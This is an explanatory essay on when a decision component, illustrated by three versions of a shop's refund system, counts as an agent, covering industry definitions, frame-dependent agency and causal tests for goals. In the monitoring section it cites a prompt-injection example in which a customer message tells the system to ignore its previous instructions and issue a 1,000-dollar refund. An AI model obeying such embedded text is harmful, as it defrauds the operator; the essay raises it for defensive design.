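# When a Decision Component Counts as an Agent, and How It Fits into a Larger System

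## What the parts are and why the label matters

A decision component is a separable part of a larger software system that makes one kind of decision. It might score loan applications for a bank, choose which program a programming assistant runs next, or decide whether a shop's customer gets a refund. Other parts collect the information, carry out the decision and write to the customer. Since about 2023, developers have built many such systems around large language models, which are programs that learn to produce text from very large amounts of existing text. Developers now call these systems "agents", and often use the same word for the parts.

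The word "agent" suggests something that pursues a goal. A component that answers only when another component calls it looks more like a capability, an operation that something else uses. It is often hard to say which description fits a given component, because its inner workings may be unknown and people use the word "agent" to mean different things.

### One refund component in three versions

A hypothetical online shop receives 1,000 refund requests a day. One component reads each request and returns "approve", "deny" or "escalate". Approved requests go to the payment system, denied requests get a refusal letter, and escalated requests go to a member of staff. The shop could build this component in at least three ways.

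The *frozen version* is a classifier, a program that sorts cases into a fixed set of classes. Its developers trained it on past decisions. It takes the price, the number of days since delivery, the reason the customer picked from a menu and the customer's earlier refunds, and returns one of the three answers. It has not changed since deployment, so it will deny a request in October if it would have denied the same request in March.

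The *learning version* starts as the same classifier, but every night a training program adjusts it based on complaints, appeals that staff upheld, and refunds that later turned out to be fraudulent. It is as fixed as the frozen version during any one day, but its answers may change considerably over a few months.

The *investigating version* is a language model that works in a loop. It reads the request, looks up the order, perhaps checks the courier's tracking record, asks the customer for a photograph of the damage, reads the reply, and continues until it can give an answer. The model itself stays the same from one day to the next, but the steps it takes vary by case, and it may ask different questions of two customers who open with the same complaint.

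To the payment system all three look alike, since each puts out the same three words.

The example is close to what firms now build. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes the market in mid-2026, based on consultations with industry. It reports that firms tend to confine customer-facing agents to narrow, high-volume work, such as answering queries from a handbook of standard procedures. Where such a system has several stages, often only one agent is active at a time.

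### The working vocabulary

- A *policy* is a rule, written or learned, that maps what a system observes to what it does. "Approve anything under 20 dollars" is a policy, and so is the mass of numbers inside a trained classifier. The shop's own regulations, such as a 30-day limit on returns, are *rules*. A component's policy may follow them or break them.
- A *decision component* ("component" for short) makes one kind of decision and can be separated from the rest. The part that answers refund requests is one, and a part that picks the language of the reply would be another.
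- A *capability* is a bounded operation that another part of the system invokes, and that other part decides how to use it. Currency conversion is a plain case: the converter has no say in when the shop converts or why.
- A *tool* is a capability behind a fixed interface, with defined inputs, outputs and errors. An order lookup takes an order number and returns either the record or the message that no such order exists.
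- An *orchestrator* divides a task, chooses which components to call and combines their results. In the shop it receives the customer's message, calls the order lookup, passes the record to the refund component and has a third part draft the reply.
- A *harness* is the software around a model that runs its loop, gives it tools and carries out its actions. When the investigating version produces text that requests order 4417, the harness runs the lookup and feeds the record back to the model.
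- *Escalation* means passing a decision to a more capable model or to a person instead of taking it. A claim for 2,000 dollars with a contradictory delivery record might go to a supervisor.

"Harness" has the least settled meaning of these words. Liu (2026), in *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness*, a United Nations University report, lists four functions: the harness mediates between the model's output and actions in the outside world, keeps state from one model call to the next, limits which actions the model may take, and holds memory, observations and the means of recovery outside the model. Liu distinguishes it from the environment (the files, databases and websites in which the agent acts) and from the platform (the commercial or institutional channel that delivers the agent to its users). Reid and colleagues use the word more narrowly. Their harness runs the loop, while a "scaffold"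 supplies particular tools, memory and services. The wider sense is more convenient for the refund example because the shop has to examine the loop and the tools together.

### What developers and researchers call an agent

OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents*, available by April 2025, defines agents as systems that independently accomplish tasks on a user's behalf. It excludes applications that contain a language model but do not let it control the sequence of steps, and it gives sentiment classifiers, which label a text as favourable or unfavourable, as an example of non-agents. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice*, posted in April 2026, similarly defines an agent as a model that directs its own processes and use of tools instead of following a fixed script. Such a model plans, acts, observes the result, adjusts and repeats. Under both definitions, the investigating version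 is an agent, but the frozen and learning versions are not. The learning version does not qualify because nightly retraining gives the classifier no control over the steps by which the shop handles a request.

*Agentic Large Language Models*, an October 2026 textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, sorts the versions differently. It describes agents as acting, observing the effects, and using the feedback "to adapt their action policy". Under this wording, the frozen version has no claim to be an agent, while the learning version has a good one, at least if the nightly training program counts as part of it. The investigating version is harder to place. Its underlying model never changes, so it qualifies only if changing course within one case counts as adapting a policy. Van Duijn and colleagues would presumably accept it, since they also define an agentic language model simply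 as a language model plus a harness, and they stress that such systems increasingly learn while in use.

An older and much broader usage counts anything that acts in an environment as an agent, including thermostats and countries. Simon Willison, a programmer who collects definitions of the word on his blog, quotes this one from the textbook by David Poole and Alan Mackworth. All three refund versions easily meet it.

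Even a single institution, the US standards institute NIST, uses "agent" in two ways. Its notice *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) describes an agent system as at least one generative model plus software that equips it with tools for "discretionary actions". Neither classifier fits that description. The description on NIST's undated web page *What is agentic AI?* includes learning from interactions and adapting to changing environments, which the notice does not require.

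Some of this disagreement has faded. Willison himself wrote in September 2025 that enough people might now share a definition of "agent". His was a language model that calls tools in a loop to achieve a goal. But *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (Bent, 2025) calls for new minimum requirements for the word. The agreement Willison describes also holds mainly among people who build with language models, and it largely concerns how agents are built. Reid and colleagues also make the loop their dividing line, but they point out that chess engines and rule-based automation have such loops.

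The definitions pick out different properties: control over the sequence of steps, change through feedback, or merely having an effect on the surroundings. For the refund component, the relevant sense of "agent" is a system whose behaviour is directed at a goal. Most of these sources mention goals or tasks somewhere, but their definitions give no procedure for finding out whether a particular component has a goal or only does what suits its builder's goal.

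### What depends on the label

The label matters in practice because a shop that classifies the component as a "capability" will tend to test, monitor and connect it like any other capability, which is a mistake for some versions of the component.

The versions differ most plainly in how the shop can check them before deployment. It can test the frozen version on a year of old requests, about 365,000, that were not used in training, and count the errors. The result stays informative as long as new requests resemble the old ones. For the learning version, the same test covers only the classifier as it was that day. To check later classifiers in advance, the shop can examine the procedure that produces them: which outcomes enter the training, how far one night's training may shift the answers, and which test each new classifier must pass before morning.

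Testing the language model alone is not enough for the investigating version. Liu argues that the model should be evaluated together with its tools, memory, permissions, loop and recovery procedures, and cites WildClawBench, a benchmark that keeps the tasks and working files the same while varying the harness. Results on the same task can differ when only the harness changes.

Reliability over repeated cases also matters. If the investigating version handles a certain kind of case correctly nine times in ten, and the attempts are independent, its chance of getting eight such cases right in a row is 0.9⁸, or about 43 percent. Liu also reports figures from τ-bench, which tests tool-using agents in simulated conversations under a business's rules. The leading agents at the time succeeded on fewer than half of the tasks, and their chance of succeeding in all eight trials of a retail task was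 below 25 percent. Those models are long out of date, so their scores are a poor guide to current ones, but the gap between succeeding once and succeeding every time still matters for a component that answers 1,000 customers a day.

After deployment, the shop needs to monitor the requests reaching the frozen version, because a new product line or a new kind of fraud can make a sound classifier wrong even though the classifier hasn't changed. The learning version's past answers also shape its future training data. If it denies an honest customer who then gives up, the shop never receives an outcome that could correct the mistake. For the investigating version, the shop needs a record of every model response, tool call and result, in order, so that someone can reconstruct why a customer got nothing. The shop also has to guard against customers who write instructions into their messages. OpenAI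 gives the example of a message that tells the system to ignore its previous instructions and start a refund of 1,000 dollars. A classifier that reads only four fields is not vulnerable to such a message. Anthropic recommends defences at several layers against this kind of attack but concedes that even together they don't guarantee protection.

It is not yet settled how much monitoring and updating must differ for agents. In January 2026, NIST asked the public how patching agent systems differs from patching ordinary software and "non-agentic AI".

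The label also affects responsibility, though only to a limited extent. Reid and colleagues hold that every agent needs an identifiable party accountable for what it does, for the business process it carries out and for the limits placed on it. They also note that dismissal and liability do not deter an agent. Calling the refund component an agent therefore gives the shop nobody new to blame, but it does give the shop more to document. For a capability, it is mostly enough to name who vouches for its accuracy and who decides how to use its answers. An agent also needs someone who sets limits on the steps it chooses by itself and answers for those steps. This is guidance on good governance, and Reid and colleagues leave how the law should treat agents' conduct to legal scholars and regulators.

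Finally, the two versions may need different interfaces. A fixed call that takes four fields and returns one answer suits the frozen version. The investigating version may need to pause for a customer's reply, ask for permission, resume after an interruption and stop when ordered to. Liu connects this difference with where control attaches. In a workflow, developers write the sequence of steps, so reviewers can inspect it before launch. In a harness, developers write the conditions under which a model may choose its own steps, and control attaches to those conditions while the system runs. Many production systems combine the two by placing a freer component at one point in a fixed sequence. The label still does not determine how a component connects to the rest of the system. For example, OpenAI lists a "refund agent" among the tools that another agent can call.

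The order of work matters when placing such a component. The shop should first decide what it is judging and why, since the classifier alone and the classifier with its nightly training may deserve different verdicts. Then it can test that object for signs of a goal and ask how much the object decides while it runs. Next it should consider the whole system, which might be an agent even if no part of it is. With those answers, the shop can connect the component to the orchestrator, set the conditions for escalation and keep a fault in one place from damaging the rest. Replacement comes last and can reopen the earlier questions, because swapping the frozen version for the learning one changes what the shop is judging even though the interface stays the same.

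## Fixing what is being judged and for what purpose

When the nightly training program changes the shop's classifier, the system has adapted if the training program counts as part of it. Otherwise, a new classifier has replaced the old one. We have to decide whether to include the training program, along with a few other choices, before asking whether the refund component is an agent.

Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, in *Defining Agency* (2009), set out three conditions for agency. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, restate them as four, because they separate having a goal from adapting towards it:

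- *A boundary.* Something marks the system off from its surroundings. A gas in a container fails, since only the container holds it together.
- *Being the source of its action.* A bird that flaps its wings is the source of the movement. A wall that falls to a wrecking ball is not.
- *A goal.* The system has a goal or norm, so its behaviour can succeed or fail. Barandiaran and colleagues exclude the tremors of Parkinson's disease, which start in the person's own body but answer to no norm of that person.
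- *Adaptation.* The system uses its inputs to choose outputs that serve the goal.

A system must meet all of these conditions to be an agent. According to Barandiaran and colleagues, a bacterium that swims towards food meets them all. The thermostat is a standard puzzle case because it seems to meet the conditions on some descriptions but not others.

### How each condition depends on a frame

Abel and colleagues argue that checking each of the four conditions requires first making a choice that the system itself does not determine. They call the four choices together a reference frame.

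An observer could draw the boundary around the thermostat's wall unit alone or include the boiler. To identify the source of action, the observer must also choose which causal variables to consider. In a model that contains only the room's temperature and the heating, the thermostat switches the heating on. If the model also contains the resident who turns the dial, the resident looks more like the source. Abel and colleagues point to a causal definition of agents whose inventors acknowledge that what counts as an agent under it depends on the variables in the model.

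Observers can too easily find a goal that fits an object's behaviour. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees perfectly fits the goal "set the room to 20 degrees", and a rock fits the goal of rolling downhill. Researchers who infer goals from behaviour face the same problem in mathematical form. A reward of zero for every outcome makes all actions equally good, so it is consistent with any behaviour. An observer therefore needs some further principle, such as a preference for simple explanations, to separate meaningful goals from empty ones.

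Whether a system adapts depends on which changes count as adaptation. A thermostat gives different outputs at 17 and 23 degrees, so it adapts if any change in output counts. But it gives the same output every time the room is at 17 degrees, so an observer could equally say that it follows a fixed rule and does not adapt.

Abel and colleagues describe this argument as purely philosophical, and they leave a mathematical definition of a frame and a formal proof as the next step. They also anticipate the objection that changing the boundary simply picks out a different system, so it's unsurprising that the verdict can change. They answer that the other three conditions depend on a frame even after the boundary is fixed.

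### What moves with the boundary and what doesn't

The best mathematical support for the claim about boundaries comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. The optimal policy is the way of choosing actions that has the highest expected total reward. Jiang (2019), in *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary*, considers a program that plays video games from the screen image. Developers commonly shrink the image before the program processes it. We can count the shrinking step as part of the game or as part of the player. The software runs identically either way, but the optimal policy can differ.

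Suppose the shop receives 100 refund claims for damage in transit. The courier recorded damage in 70 cases, all genuine, and the other 30 claims are false. A preparatory step deletes the courier's record, after which all 100 claims look the same. If that step belongs to the environment, no policy can distinguish the claims, so the best one approves them all and gets 70 right. If the step belongs to the component, the environment supplies the record, and the best policy gets all 100 right. A component that approves every claim is therefore optimal under the first boundary and gets 30 fewer claims right than the best policy under the second, although it makes the same decisions in both cases.

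Jiang points out that a fixed policy's expected return is the same wherever the boundary is drawn, since one can estimate it by running the policy and averaging the rewards. So the shop's count of wrong refunds stays the same too, but a claim that the component "does as well as it could" depends on the boundary. Theoretical guarantees can also depend on it. In Jiang's smallest example, a standard theorem guarantees an average reward of 0.5 under one description and only −0.5 under another, though a learning program could not tell the two apart. Jiang then reworks the analysis of one learning algorithm so that its assumptions and guarantees no longer depend on the boundary.

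The frozen version learned from past decisions by the shop's staff. If the staff looked at photographs and courier records, and the classifier gets only four fields, their decisions may be a poor guide to what the classifier should do with those fields. Jiang constructs an extreme case in which demonstrations by an optimal decision-maker are completely useless to a learner that receives less information. In a real shop, the past decisions would presumably still be of some use, but more examples of the same kind would not remove the problem.

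The boundary may also move during use. *The Agent-Environment Boundary* (Gupta, 2024) suggests that the distinction between actions and observations can change as an agent's control and understanding grow. Giving the investigating version a new tool would be a good reason to re-examine its boundary.

### Three boundaries around the refund component

Suppose the classifier gives each request a score between 0 and 1 for how likely a refund is to be justified. Staff set thresholds so that the shop approves requests that score at least 0.8, denies those below 0.3 and escalates the rest. In March the component denies most claims for chipped mugs, and staff uphold many of the appeals. By late April the learning version approves such claims.

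**The classifier alone** takes in four fields and outputs a score. The thresholds determine whether a score of 0.74 leads to a payment or to review by a supervisor, so the classifier doesn't settle the decision. The April classifier is a different object from the March classifier, so nothing inside this boundary adapted to the appeals. The classifier adapts only in the loose sense that it gives different outputs for different inputs, as a table of postage rates does. If it has a goal, the goal came from training, and any test for it has to examine a system that no longer changes.

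If the system being judged is **the classifier plus nightly retraining**, its inputs also include complaints, upheld appeals and discovered frauds, and its outputs include tomorrow's classifier as well as today's scores. This combined system did change its treatment of chipped mugs in response to outcomes. The obvious candidate for its goal is whatever the training program rewards, which might be fewer upheld appeals and fewer fraudulent refunds. To check whether the system pursues that goal, the shop would have to alter the outcomes and watch for several nights.

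The system being judged can also be **the classifier plus the staff who set its thresholds**. Before Christmas, staff lower the approval threshold from 0.8 to 0.7, so a request that scores 0.74 now gets a refund instead of an escalation, although nobody changed the classifier. This larger system adapts even if the classifier is frozen, and the staff can state its goal. That makes the verdict easy but not very informative, since the people may be supplying all of the agency. Whether the whole is an agent in its own right is a harder question. Tomczyk, in *I Act Therefore I Live?*, argues that intention-based accounts of agency cannot show that such mixed systems are autonomous agents, but that the tradition behind the conditions of Barandiaran and colleagues can.

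### Does this make agency arbitrary?

Abel and colleagues show that a verdict on agency needs prior commitments, and that plausible commitments can lead to opposite verdicts. For example, redrawing the line around a system can turn a non-agent into an agent. Because they call the choices in a frame arbitrary, the verdict may seem to be up to whoever draws the line. But their argument doesn't show that all commitments are equally good, and they mention principles for ruling some out.

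A verdict on whether something is an agent resembles a measurement of speed, in that it depends on the frame of reference but is settled once the frame is given. A passenger on a train is at rest relative to the seat and moves at 100 kilometres an hour relative to the track. Unlike speeds, which physics can convert from one frame to another, we have no formula for converting a verdict on the classifier alone into a verdict on the classifier plus its training.

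Barandiaran and colleagues would reject the objection's starting point, and with it much of what Abel and colleagues built on their conditions. They accept that an observer can group a table, a pen and a lamp as one "workplace", but deny that such a grouping could be an agent. If an agent needed an observer to mark it off, that observer, also an agent, would need another, and so on without end. In their view, an agent draws its own boundary. It is a network of processes that keep each other going and would run down in isolation, and its norms come from what the network needs to last. They don't restrict this to living things. In *Emergence and Autonomous Agency*, Barandiaran (2025) still grounds agency in self-sustaining organisation.

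The shop's classifier clearly fails that standard. Its numbers stay on the disk whatever it answers, and the shop sets its boundaries. Adding the nightly training probably doesn't help, because Barandiaran and colleagues treat a part that regulates by a fixed norm, independent of the system's current state, as an external constraint. Their account avoids arbitrariness, but it seems to count none of the three refund versions as an agent, and the shop still has to decide how to test them.

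Finding the boundary in the system's own dynamics is also difficult in practice. In *Formal approaches to a definition of agents*, Biehl (2018) wrote that no accepted formal method existed for the class of systems he studied. He proposes looking for patterns in which every part makes every other part more probable. Soap bubbles also pass this test, and applying it to large systems requires heavy approximation. The thesis does not define the pursuit of goals.

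A more useful reply is that the shop can choose the frame to suit its purpose. The classifier and today's thresholds are enough to predict tomorrow's answers. To predict December's answers in October, the shop also has to include the nightly training. For a safety analysis, it should include every process that can change the answers without a deliberate decision by staff, and therefore also the appeals data, which a fraudster might manipulate. For accountability, it should include the staff who set the thresholds. Abel and colleagues mention one principle of this kind, which is to choose the frame that predicts or explains best, but they leave open which principles are defensible. The one they mention builds on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that calling something an agent is justified when it is useful.

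The reply leaves other problems open. A purpose narrows the choice of frame but doesn't always settle it. For instance, the staff who uphold appeals shape the training data, and it is unclear whether a prediction for December should include them. Two legitimate purposes can also give different verdicts on the same day, which is awkward if the shop's inventory of systems has a single box for "agent". And people can choose a purpose to get the verdict they want. CSIS's *Lost in Definition*, a brief on defence procurement from a Washington research institute, notes that vendors who market powerful tool-using systems as simple assistants escape scrutiny. It also remains open whether the component is an agent independently of anyone's interest in it, though we can probably test and connect the component without answering that.

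### Does the shop need the word at all?

There is a good case for the deflationary view, which would drop the label "agent" and list the properties that matter. The shop's decisions about testing, monitoring and record-keeping all followed from whether the component changes overnight, chooses its own steps, or reads free text from customers. None of them needed the label. Once the boundary is fixed, the other three conditions allow eight combinations of yes and no, and "not an agent" covers seven of them, so it doesn't show which conditions a component fails. The label adds nothing for someone who already has the three answers. Arguments about borderline cases also take up time that the shop could spend finding out what the component does.

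This argument is mostly right, but it still requires choosing a frame. Any list of properties would include "adapts to outcomes", and whether the refund component has that property depends on whether the training program counts as part of it. A goal is also an unusual item on such a list. If a system is directed at a goal, we should expect it to find another route when its usual one is blocked, including routes that nobody tested. That expectation is the main reason to keep asking about agency, and a list of observed properties may miss it.

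Bent, by contrast, wants to keep the word "agent" but define it more strictly. Systems that met the new minimum requirements would receive grades on five dimensions: interaction with the environment, complexity of goals, coherence over time, learning and autonomy. Bent's reason is largely about communication. Researchers may be able to keep several meanings apart, but journalists and regulators can't easily do so, and benchmark makers build in whichever meaning they assume. This is a fair point against simply dropping the word, since a shop can't stop its suppliers from using it. But Bent concedes a good deal to the deflationary view, because most of the information is in the grades rather than the word.

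Bent's scheme also has the boundary problem. It places basic classifiers below the minimum for agents, yet its entry-level example of learning in an agent is a document classifier that developers update in periodic batches. Both classifications can be right only if the document system includes more than its classifier. The shop's learning version falls between these two cases, and Bent doesn't say where to draw its boundary.

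CSIS changes the question. It distinguishes an internalist view, which locates agency in a bounded technical system, from an embodied view, which locates it in interaction with an environment. On the relational view, which CSIS favours for national security, agency arises from the way technology, people and institutions fit together. Its proposed classification asks:

- where the system sits in the workflow;
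- what it may start without approval;
- which people or other systems it works with;
- who is responsible when it acts;
- how earlier design choices shape its outputs;
- which human routines it disrupts.

These questions apply well to the shop. A classifier that can pay out 2,000 dollars on its own poses a different risk from an identical one that drafts a recommendation, and examining the classifier alone would not reveal the difference. The last question might reveal that staff no longer read denied requests. But the answers show little about whether the component pursues anything. Two components with the same place and authority would be classified the same way, even if one had learned to deny whichever customers rarely appeal. CSIS itself keeps the internalist and embodied views for narrower jobs, such as testing models and certifying physical platforms.

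The shop can combine these approaches if it states the frame in its claims. No one can check the claim "The refund component is an agent" until the shop makes it more specific, for example "With nightly training included, and over a month, the refund system changes its answers in ways that reduce upheld appeals."

### Signs that nobody fixed the boundary

The most common mistake is probably to credit a component with adaptation that comes from retraining it. For example, a supplier might report that a classifier "learned" to accept claims for chipped mugs, then cite tests of a single night's copy as evidence that it is safe. The report describes the classifier together with its training, but the tests don't cover the training.

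A related mistake is to treat an outside schedule as the component's own choice. *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (Tsiokos, 2026) demonstrates this in a small simulated world using empowerment, a measure of how much a system's available actions can affect later outcomes. Empowerment was 1 bit when the schedule was wrongly modeled as the system's action, and 0 bits when it was modeled correctly. If the finance department tightens refunds at the end of every month, an analyst who leaves the department out of the model could wrongly conclude that the component is protecting the shop's budget.

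A report can also draw the component's boundary inconsistently when it gives accuracy figures. Suppose the component decides 600 of the day's 1,000 requests and gets 528 right, or 88 percent, while staff decide the 400 escalated ones and get 396 right. The shop as a whole is right in 92.4 percent of cases. A report that gives 92.4 percent as the component's accuracy but attributes the errors to the staff counts the staff as part of the component only for the successes.

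## Testing whether the component would adapt to different consequences

Once the shop has fixed a boundary, it can test the system inside by changing the consequences of that system's answers. For example, if approvals start to cost the shop more, it can check whether the system approves fewer requests. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses this kind of question to define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects on the world.

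Kenton and colleagues ask what a system would do under changed conditions, because they want to separate behaviour that has a reason from behaviour that merely turns out well. A firm sets a price because it expects the price to bring in profit, and it would probably choose another if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to prices. A rock that happens to fit a pipe blocks the water very well, but it would be the same size if the pipe were wider. Watching the rock does not reveal this difference, so Kenton and colleagues criticise an earlier definition that considers only how well an objective compresses a system's actual behaviour.

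### Single events and the mechanisms behind them

The main example is a mouse in a row of three squares. The mouse starts in the middle and chooses to go left or right. The floor is icy, so with probability 0.75 the mouse reaches the side it chose, and otherwise it slips to the opposite side. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. The mouse scores 1 if it gets the cheese and 0 if it doesn't.

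Three *object-level variables* describe a single run: the mouse's choice, its final position and its score. The choice affects the position, which affects the score. A causal graph shows each influence as an arrow, or *edge*. Each object-level variable also has a *mechanism variable*, which specifies how that variable depends on the things that affect it. The mechanism for the choice is the mouse's policy, the mechanism for the position is the chance of slipping, and the mechanism for the score is the probable location of the cheese.

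The difference between an object-level variable and a mechanism is easiest to see when the same situation repeats. If we move the cheese in one run, after the mouse has formed its habits, we change only an object-level variable, and the mouse has no chance to adjust. If we usually put the cheese on the left in all future runs, we change a mechanism. The mouse can learn this by trial and error, and we can see whether its policy changes. In the shop, the approval of order 4417 is an object-level event, while the component's way of answering such requests is a mechanism.

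### The mouse calculation

A mouse that goes right can get the cheese in two ways. It can move as intended when the cheese is on the right, or slip when the cheese is on the left:

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.675 + 0.025 = 0.70

If the mouse goes left, its chance of getting the cheese is 0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.30. So a mouse that wants the cheese should go right.

Suppose the cheese is on the right with probability 0.1 instead of 0.9. The two results swap, and a mouse that knows about the change will go left. Since nothing else has changed, the new behaviour reveals an edge from the mechanism for the score to the mouse's policy. We can find a second edge, from the mechanism for the position, by making the ice so slippery that the mouse usually ends up on the side it didn't choose.

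| Chance of moving as intended | Chance that the cheese is on the right | Success if it goes right | Success if it goes left | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.30 | right |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.70 | left |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.70 | left |
| 0.75 | 0.6 | 0.55 | 0.45 | right |

The last row shows how the test can mislead. The cheese is now much less likely to be on the right, but going right is still best, so a mouse that cares only about cheese won't change its behaviour. An experimenter who tried only this change would find no edge. The test needs a change large enough to make a different policy best.

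### From edges to decisions and goals

The mouse's policy responds to both the ice and the cheese's location, but the mouse presumably cares where it stands only as a way of getting cheese. Kenton and colleagues cut links in the graph to distinguish what an agent cares about for its own sake from what it cares about as a means to something else.

If the mouse gets the cheese equally often wherever it ends up, it has no reason to respond to changes in the ice, so the edge from the position's mechanism disappears. The position therefore mattered to the mouse only as a means of getting the cheese. The edge from the score's mechanism remains under this kind of test, because the score has no effects in the graph to remove.

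Next, suppose the mouse's choice no longer affects where it ends up. No choice can now help it get the cheese, so the mouse should stop responding to the cheese's location. If it still responded, the cheese would be influencing its behaviour for some reason other than what the behaviour achieves.

Kenton and colleagues call an edge *terminal* if it survives when we cut off everything beyond its source, but disappears when we cut off the effects of the choice. A terminal edge runs from the mechanism of a *utility*, which is something the system values for its own sake, to the mechanism of a *decision*. The whole procedure goes as follows:

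1. Take two variables, hold all the others fixed, change one of the two and see whether the other responds. Repeat this for every pair, with the mechanisms included.
2. Make the two cuts for each edge between mechanisms, to find out which edges are terminal.
3. Label the variable at the receiving end of each terminal edge as a decision and the one at the other end as a utility.
4. Assign decisions and utilities to the same agent if terminal edges connect them.

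Kenton and colleagues prove that this procedure gives the correct graph under five assumptions, some of which are very demanding. For example, every agent has to choose a best policy in every situation, and the experimenter has to be able to set each mechanism in any way while keeping the agent informed. Separate agents also can't share a utility. In one of the paper's examples, a human and a robot assistant do, and the procedure wrongly assigns all their decisions to a single agent. Under weaker assumptions, the procedure still finds the decisions but may also report some that aren't there.

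A real refund component won't always choose the best policy, so the shop shouldn't expect the guarantee to hold. It can still use the procedure to help choose which experiments to run.

### Agency that comes from the creation process

Suppose someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room. The thermostat will keep switching it on whenever the room is cold, so it fails the test. But if its designers had known about the rewiring, they would probably have designed a different thermostat. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the thermostat alone is not an agent, but the thermostat together with its creation process is.

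The paper applies the same reasoning to policies produced by reinforcement learning. Training in a different environment would have produced a different policy, but once training is over, the policy stays the same even if its actions begin to have different effects. So the frozen policy is generally not an agent, but the training process and the policy together are. The paper presents this as an insight about simple agents, which often get much of their goal-directedness from whatever made them. The word "generally" leaves room for a policy that can adapt while it runs, which will matter for the investigating version.

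A training process alone doesn't make a component an agent. *Emergence of Agency from a Causal Perspective*, a master's thesis by Ånestrand (2024), models learning step by step and then derives a graph of the system after learning has settled down. Some training processes settle on the same behaviour whatever the environment is like, so the behaviour hasn't adapted to consequences. Behaviour can also change too much. Ånestrand compares such a system to a person who constantly changes their mind, and suggests that we might do better to model that person as part of the environment, since it is unclear what goal the changes serve. To establish agency, the shop therefore has to show more than that it runs a nightly training program. It has to show that different outcomes lead to different classifiers, and that each classifier is reasonably stable while the outcomes stay the same.

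### Learners built from several parts

Many reinforcement learning systems have two parts, an actor and a critic. The critic predicts how much reward each possible action will bring, and the actor chooses an action based on these predictions. In the model that Kenton and colleagues use, the actor's utility is the critic's prediction for the chosen action. The critic's utility is the negative of the squared difference between the predicted and actual reward. If the critic predicts 5 and the actual reward is 3, the actor's utility is 5 and the critic's is −4.

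Suppose actions begin to affect the world differently. The critic's best policy changes because its old predictions are wrong. The actor's best policy doesn't change if we hold the critic fixed, because the actor's score depends only on the critic's prediction. The procedure therefore finds two agents with different utilities, neither of which directly pursues the reward.

The paper warns against treating the actor as a passive mechanism and drawing the critic as the only agent. The usual analysis of incentives would then imply that the system is not trying to influence the reward, which is wrong in any ordinary sense. Kenton and colleagues do accept a coarser graph in which the whole system is a single agent that pursues the reward, but they don't argue for it. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) justifies the coarser graph by showing that it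 is a valid simplification of the detailed one.

Another example in the paper is closer to the shop's situation. A recommendation system chooses content to maximise the clicks predicted by a model, rather than actual clicks. Earlier work judged this design safe, arguing that the system has no incentive to change users' opinions. Kenton and colleagues reply that this depends on where the model came from. If developers fitted it to past data about users, a change in how people react to recommendations would change the model and therefore the system's policy, so the system would be adapting to its own influence on people.

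The shop could easily make this mistake too. Suppose the only fraud data its component receives is a score from a supplier, who updates the scoring model every month. The component's answers could then adapt to fraud through the supplier's updates, even though nobody retrains the component.

### One intervention on three refund versions

Suppose that getting a first refund leads more customers to come back with false claims. Approving an honest but borderline first claim brings the shop an average of 10 dollars in future business, minus the cost of any false claims that follow. If that cost rises from 2 dollars to 15, the value of approval falls from 8 dollars to −5. If denial is worth nothing either way, the shop's best answer changes from "approve" to "deny", so the intervention is large enough to be a fair test.

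To check whether the classifier's policy has changed, the shop can submit the same set of old requests before and after the intervention and compare the answers. Counting approvals isn't enough, because the frozen version takes the customer's number of earlier refunds as one of its four fields. When fraudsters return, this number goes up, and the classifier may deny more requests even though its policy is the same.

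The frozen version will give every old request the same answer as before, so it fails the test on its own. It passes if we include the process that created it, because its developers would have trained it differently had they known about the repeat fraud. But that process ended at deployment, so it won't protect the shop from a new kind of fraud this October unless someone restarts it.

**The learning version** also fails the test if we consider one day's classifier by itself. If we include the nightly training, its policy will probably change after a while, provided that staff discover the frauds and record them where the training program can use them. We also need to know what the training is directed at. A program that compares the classifier's answers with the discovered frauds will teach it to deny repeat claims, but not to deny an honest first claim that might attract them. A program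 that rewards each approval by the money the shop later gains or loses would teach it to deny both.

The second cut can separate these two goals. For a month, the shop could let staff decide every refund while the component keeps answering and retraining without affecting payments. A component whose reward is the shop's money should stop responding to fraud, because its answers no longer affect that money. A component trained for accuracy would keep responding unless its answers also stopped affecting the error score used in training. It resembles the critic, which is trained to predict well rather than to increase reward. I expect most classifiers that developers retrain on recorded outcomes to be trained for accuracy in this way, so a shop that says its component "tries to reduce losses" may well be wrong.

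**The investigating version** starts each case without information about last week's frauds. If its instructions, tools and stored notes contain no sign of the change, it will presumably handle the old requests much as before. Language models often vary randomly in their responses, so the shop should run each request several times.

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, a group that includes some of the same researchers, treat adaptation as a matter of degree in a later post, *Agency from a Causal Perspective*. They suggest measuring how fast a system adapts, how much performance it recovers, which changes in its environment it can handle, and whether it can adapt to a new goal. A learning version that becomes stricter within three nights would score better on speed than one that needs two months.

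### Can a frozen language model pass?

We can also tell the investigating version about the repeat fraud. Whether a change in its answers then counts as a change of policy depends on how we define its policy. If the policy is the mapping from every possible text to a response, it is as fixed as the classifier's, and the warning is only another input. If the policy is how the model handles refund requests under a particular set of instructions and notes, the warning can change it.

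The second definition fits better with how Kenton and colleagues treat people. They count humans as agents because humans would usually change their behaviour if they learned that their actions had new consequences, and they mention that natural language is an easy way to tell them. It would be strange to pass a clerk who becomes stricter after a morning briefing but fail a model that does the same after reading the briefing. However, the clerk will probably remember the briefing tomorrow, while the model will need to be given it again, so the system that passes is the model together with the harness that supplies the briefing.

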